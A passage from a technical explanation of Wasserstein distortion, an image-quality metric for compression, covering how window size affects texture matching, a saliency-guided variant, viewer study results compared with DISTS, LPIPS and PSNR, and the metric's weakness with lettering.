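In DISTS, extra texture in one region can offset missing texture in another. Local windows prevent this. The window size σ determines how exact the match must be. When σ is close to zero, the metric compares features point by point, as LPIPS does. With larger windows, a different patch of the same texture also counts as a match.

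The grass example from section 7 shows the effect. The responses are (0, 0, 4, 4) for the original, (0, 4, 0, 4) for the different grass, and (1, 1, 1, 1) for the smoothed grass. The table gives the average distance for windows that don't overlap.

| Window | Different grass | Smoothed grass |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 2 | 2 |
| Two positions | 2.83 | 2 |
| Four positions | 0 | 2.24 |

The different grass scores better only with the widest window, where its score is perfect. At that width the metric misses the difference, more or less by design. Ballé and colleagues base it on peripheral vision, which registers the character of a texture but not the position of each blade. Missing the difference does no harm as long as people don't examine that part of the picture closely.

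The group tried a constant σ of 8 pixels and a σ that varied with a saliency map, which is a network's prediction of where people will look. The varying σ is 16 pixels where the predicted attention is zero, 8 where it is average and 4 where it is three times the average. The encoder and decoder also generate the same random noise from a common seed, which provides the shared randomness described in section 2. Without this noise, the codec had to approximate grass with regular structures such as straight lines.

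In a viewer study with 41 photographs and 16,659 comparisons, the versions of C3 trained on Wasserstein distortion clearly beat those trained on squared error, MS-SSIM and LPIPS. The comparison doesn't test LPIPS alone, because training on it was unstable until the group added an equal weight of squared error, which Wasserstein distortion didn't need. HiFiC did slightly better than C3 for the same number of bits.

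The metric's scores also matched viewers' preferences well. Across 29 combinations of codec and bitrate, their rank correlation with the viewers' Elo scores was 0.913, compared with 0.724 for DISTS, 0.699 for LPIPS and 0.298 for PSNR. Six of the 29 combinations came from codecs trained on Wasserstein distortion, so optimising for it had not destroyed its agreement with viewers, whereas optimising for VSI did (section 4). Its lead was smaller on individual choices, of which it predicted 73 per cent correctly and LPIPS 70 per cent. People agree with one another on about 80 per cent of such choices.

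Its weakness is lettering, which the constant σ treats as texture. In a photograph of a camera, the name on the lens became an illegible pattern. With the saliency map, the name was readable in a file of almost the same size, because the map predicted that people would look at the camera. In another photograph, lettering in the background, where the map predicted little attention, stayed illegible. PICO's text detector doesn't depend on where people are likely to look, but it gives no extra protection to a face or a tattoo, which a saliency map might.
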